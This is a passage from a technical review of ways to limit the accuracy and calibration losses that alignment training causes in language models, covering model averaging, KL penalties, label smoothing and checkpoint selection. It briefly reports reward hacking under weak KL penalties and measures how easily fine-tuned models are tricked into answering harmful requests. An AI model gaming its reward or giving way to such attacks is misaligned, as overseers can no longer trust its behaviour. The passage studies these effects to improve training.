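Several averaged models are more accurate than both of the models they were made from. The equal-weight average of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma models scores 2.5 points higher on MMLU-Pro than the base model and 4.1 points higher than the assistant. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen average reaches 45.8% with a weight of 0.7, compared with 43.6% for the base model and 43.1% for the assistant. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so differences of this size are unlikely to be due to chance. Llama's gain on GPQA, from 31.5% to 33.0%, is less certain because that test has only a few hundred distinct questions.

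Averaging also improves calibration, but doesn't fully restore it. The equal-weight Gemma averages have about half the ECE of the assistants, but still six to eleven times that of the base models. Hu and colleagues report no AUROC, so the lower ECE may come mostly from lower confidence on all answers, similar to the effect of temperature scaling. Averaging has the advantage that it can also change the answers themselves. It also made the models' outputs more varied.

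### What the averages lose

Hu and colleagues suggest equal weights as a default that works well across benchmarks. But at that setting, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma follows instructions 47.5% of the time, compared with 77.1% for the assistant, and loses 13 points on hard maths. Choosing the mixing weight by MMLU-Pro accuracy alone would produce a more knowledgeable model that often fails to follow instructions.

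A weight of 0.9 on the assistant looks much better for Gemma. The larger model loses 3 points on IFEval and none on maths, while its ECE falls from 0.478 to 0.341. At the same weight, Llama's instruction-following score nearly halves.

That drop is suspiciously sudden. Llama's ECE hardly changes between weights of 0 and 0.9, then triples between 0.9 and 1. IFEval rises by 31 points up to 0.9 and by another 34 from there to 1. Several other results also jump over that last step. One possible reason is that the released assistants answered in their chat format and the averaged models did not. If so, part of the apparent improvement at 0.9 comes from dropping the chat format, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the format can raise ECE by itself.

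Comparing the averages with each other avoids this problem. Lowering the weight from 0.9 to 0.5 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma reduces ECE from 0.430 to 0.265 and raises MMLU-Pro accuracy by 2.6 points. Averaging therefore does affect calibration, but the same change lowers the IFEval score by 29 points.

The safety results are worse. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic output where higher scores are safer, the Gemma assistant scored 86.4 and its base model 43.2. The average with a weight of 0.9 scored 58.2, and the average with equal weights scored at the base model's level. Qwen's assistant scored 82.8 and its base model 60.3, and every average scored between 57.8 and 59.3.

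Hu and colleagues write that no average is less safe than its base model, which is already public. Qwen's ToxiGen scores contradict this, though only by a point or two. Most of the averages also scored slightly higher than both parents on a test of hazardous knowledge. The comparison with the base model is relevant to whether an average adds to the risk from models already available online. For a company replacing its assistant with an average, the relevant comparison is with the assistant, and the average has lost much of the assistant's protection against toxic output. Neither test measures refusals of harmful requests, so the effect on refusals is unknown.

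### Penalising drift during training

A KL penalty acts during training instead of afterwards, by keeping the model close to a reference model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) links smaller penalties to more reward hacking, which the penalty is meant to prevent. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) argues that a strong enough penalty limits the loss of calibration if the reference model is itself calibrated, as a base model usually is.

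By Pinsker's inequality, if the KL divergence between two models on some question is k, no answer's probability can differ between them by more than √(k/2). With k at 0.02, an answer that has a probability of 0.60 in the reference model stays between 0.50 and 0.70 in the other. With k at 0.5, a probability can change by up to 0.50, so the limit gives little protection. The limit applies only to the question on which k was measured, and a small average over the training prompts still allows large changes on unusual questions.

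Most alignment training measures the penalty from the SFT model, which is often overconfident already, so the penalty helps to preserve that overconfidence.

*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) proposes changing the SFT loss instead. Label smoothing sets the target probability for each token slightly below 1, for example 0.9, and spreads the rest over the other tokens. Like a cap on preference margins, this limits how far training pushes the model's confidence. But it sets the same target for facts the model knows and facts it doesn't, so on its own it doesn't directly teach the model which answers to doubt.

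Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, tested how much the choice of objective matters as training gets longer. They used LoRA to fine-tune already aligned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on maths, engineering, law or cybersecurity. They kept the data and settings the same and compared six objectives, including SFT, DPO and a version with a KL penalty. They then tried to trick each model into answering harmful requests and tested it for manipulative and narcissistic traits.

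After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, models trained with all six objectives were about equally easy to trick. By 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, their vulnerability differed. It rose steadily with SFT and DPO and more slowly with the KL penalty, while ORPO, which adds a preference term to SFT, had the lowest rate of successful attacks. On the personality tests, models trained with SFT and DPO showed clear drift at 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, but those trained with ORPO or the KL penalty showed no significant drift. A short trial run could easily fail to show such differences.

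ORPO's robustness came with lower maths accuracy. After 800,000 tokens of maths training, attacks on the Llama model succeeded 8.7% of the time and it solved 60.0% of the problems. With inoculation prompting, attacks succeeded 9.3% of the time and the model solved 73.5% of the problems. This method adds an explicit request for bad behaviour to half of the training prompts, so that the model learns to connect the behaviour with the request.

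The evidence for the KL penalty is mixed. Averaged over all attacks and training lengths, attacks succeeded 11.5% of the time against the Llama model trained on maths with the penalty. This was the highest rate of the six objectives and clearly above the 8.5% for plain SFT. On the other three subjects, the averages for all six objectives were within about 1.6 percentage points of each other. The penalty therefore seems to help against some attacks in long training runs, but it doesn't make models safer in general.

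None of this measures calibration. TruthfulQA scores stayed mostly stable under every objective, which is mildly reassuring about false answers but doesn't show how confident the models were in them. The most direct evidence is still Huang and colleagues' small DPO test, in which doubling β (DPO's equivalent of the KL weight) barely reduced the number of confident errors.

### Choosing which model to keep

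All of these methods leave the developer with a choice. A training run produces a series of checkpoints, averaging turns each checkpoint into a range of models, and the developer must set the strength of any penalty. Over-fitting to the alignment task often becomes a problem only because the developer picks the candidate with the best alignment score. The Alpaca-trained model was chosen this way after losing nearly 7 points of factual accuracy.

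A better procedure measures four things for every candidate, on questions kept out of training:

- **Known facts.** Use questions that the starting model always gets right, as Kaplan and colleagues did. Count declined answers as failures, so that a model can't do well by refusing to answer.
- **Unanswerable questions.** Ask about invented people or unrecorded events, and count how often the model answers anyway.
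- **Unrelated tasks.** Use abilities that the training never mentions, such as maths and translation for a model trained to be polite.
- **The alignment target.** For refusals, include harmless requests that merely sound dangerous.

The first two sets can also test confidence. The developer can count confident errors on the unanswerable questions and use AUROC over both sets to check whether the model gives higher confidence to facts it knows than to ones it has made up. Measuring ECE requires another set of ordinary questions, because the known facts are unusually easy by design. The developer should also rerun all the tests on the starting model, since some of the facts it seemed to know will have been lucky guesses.

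The developer sets limits before looking at any results, then picks the candidate with the best alignment score among those that meet them. To use invented numbers, a company might require its assistant to have an alignment score of at least 80%, let accuracy on known facts and unrelated tasks fall by at most 2 points, and let the share of unanswerable questions it answers rise by at most 2 points.

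| Candidate | Alignment target | Known facts right | Unanswerable questions answered | Unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 35% | 92% | 50% | 70% |
| Early checkpoint | 71% | 92% | 49% | 70% |
| Middle checkpoint | 82% | 88% | 58% | 68% |
| Final checkpoint | 88% | 81% | 72% | 63% |
| Average, 40% final | 66% | 92% | 48% | 70% |
| Average, 70% final | 84% | 90% | 51% | 69% |

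The final checkpoint has the best alignment score but breaks the other three limits. Only the average with 70% of its weight on the final checkpoint meets every limit. Choosing it over the final checkpoint lowers the alignment score by 4 points, but for every 1,000 questions of each kind, the model gets 90 more known facts right and makes up 210 fewer answers.

These scores come from validation data and probably overstate the chosen model's performance. If ten equally good models with a true accuracy of 90% each answered 1,000 different questions, the best of them would score about 91.5% by luck. The company therefore needs a separate test set, with different people and places, to use once on the chosen model and the starting model. If the chosen model scores 82% on alignment there and gets 89% of known facts right, compared with 91% for the starting model, the company should publish those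 figures. If it used the results to decide to try another candidate, the test set would become more validation data.

If no candidate passes, the company can change the training or accept a loss it has measured, but it shouldn't quietly relax the limits until its preferred candidate passes. The limits are a matter of judgement. A medical service might allow almost no invented answers, while a tool for writing stories could ignore them.

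### Access, scale and comparison

Averaging requires the weights of both the base model and the assistant. The company that trained the assistant has them, but customers who use it over the internet don't, and some developers release an assistant without its base model. Even fewer people can mix in pretraining text, because most developers keep it private. Outsiders can still use the selection procedure to compare finished assistants, though without the base model they can't tell which facts an assistant has lost.

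It is also unclear how well the results carry over to the largest models. Ouyang and colleagues tested mixing on a model with 175 billion parameters, but that was in 2022 and they did not measure calibration. The averaging studies only tested models with up to 27 billion parameters. Within the Gemma family, averaging worked better on larger models, which is encouraging. However, the two models must be similar enough that averaging them produces a working model, and long reinforcement learning might make them too different. Vennemeyer and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to much larger models or to training that updates all the weights.

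The hardest objection to answer is that researchers rarely test the remedies side by side. One of the few direct comparisons that includes calibration is much less favourable to averaging. In *EpiCaR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) trained models on their own correct solutions to maths problems, then tried averaging the trained models with the originals. Their alternative keeps the training on correct solutions, but also shows the model both correct and wrong ones and trains it to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a solution is correct. The table gives the ECE of the model's confidence in that "yes".

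| Model | Original | After self-training | With averaging | EpiCaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.377 | 0.108 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.492 | 0.415 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.111 | 0.297 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.240 | 0.137 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.190 | 0.131 |

Averaging barely changed calibration, but in most rows self-training hadn't made it much worse, so there was little to repair. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen is a better test because its ECE had risen by 0.180. Averaging removed only 0.033 of that increase, while temperature scaling brought ECE down to 0.154 and EpiCaR brought it down to 0.137. EpiCaR also raised this model's AUROC from 0.765 to 0.835, so its confidence became more informative as well as lower.

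EpiCaR made the smallest Qwen model's calibration much worse. It greatly reduced ECE for the 3-billion-parameter Llama, but AUROC hardly changed. That Llama model solved fewer than one problem in ten, so it could lower its ECE a great deal just by answering "no" more often.

Yeom and colleagues studied maths self-training, which isn't alignment training, and didn't test instruction-following, refusals or factual recall. Lin and colleagues compared far more remedies but didn't measure calibration. Hu and colleagues did, but they tested no remedy that acts during training. The remedy with the best trade-off in one study could easily do poorly on the measures used in another.
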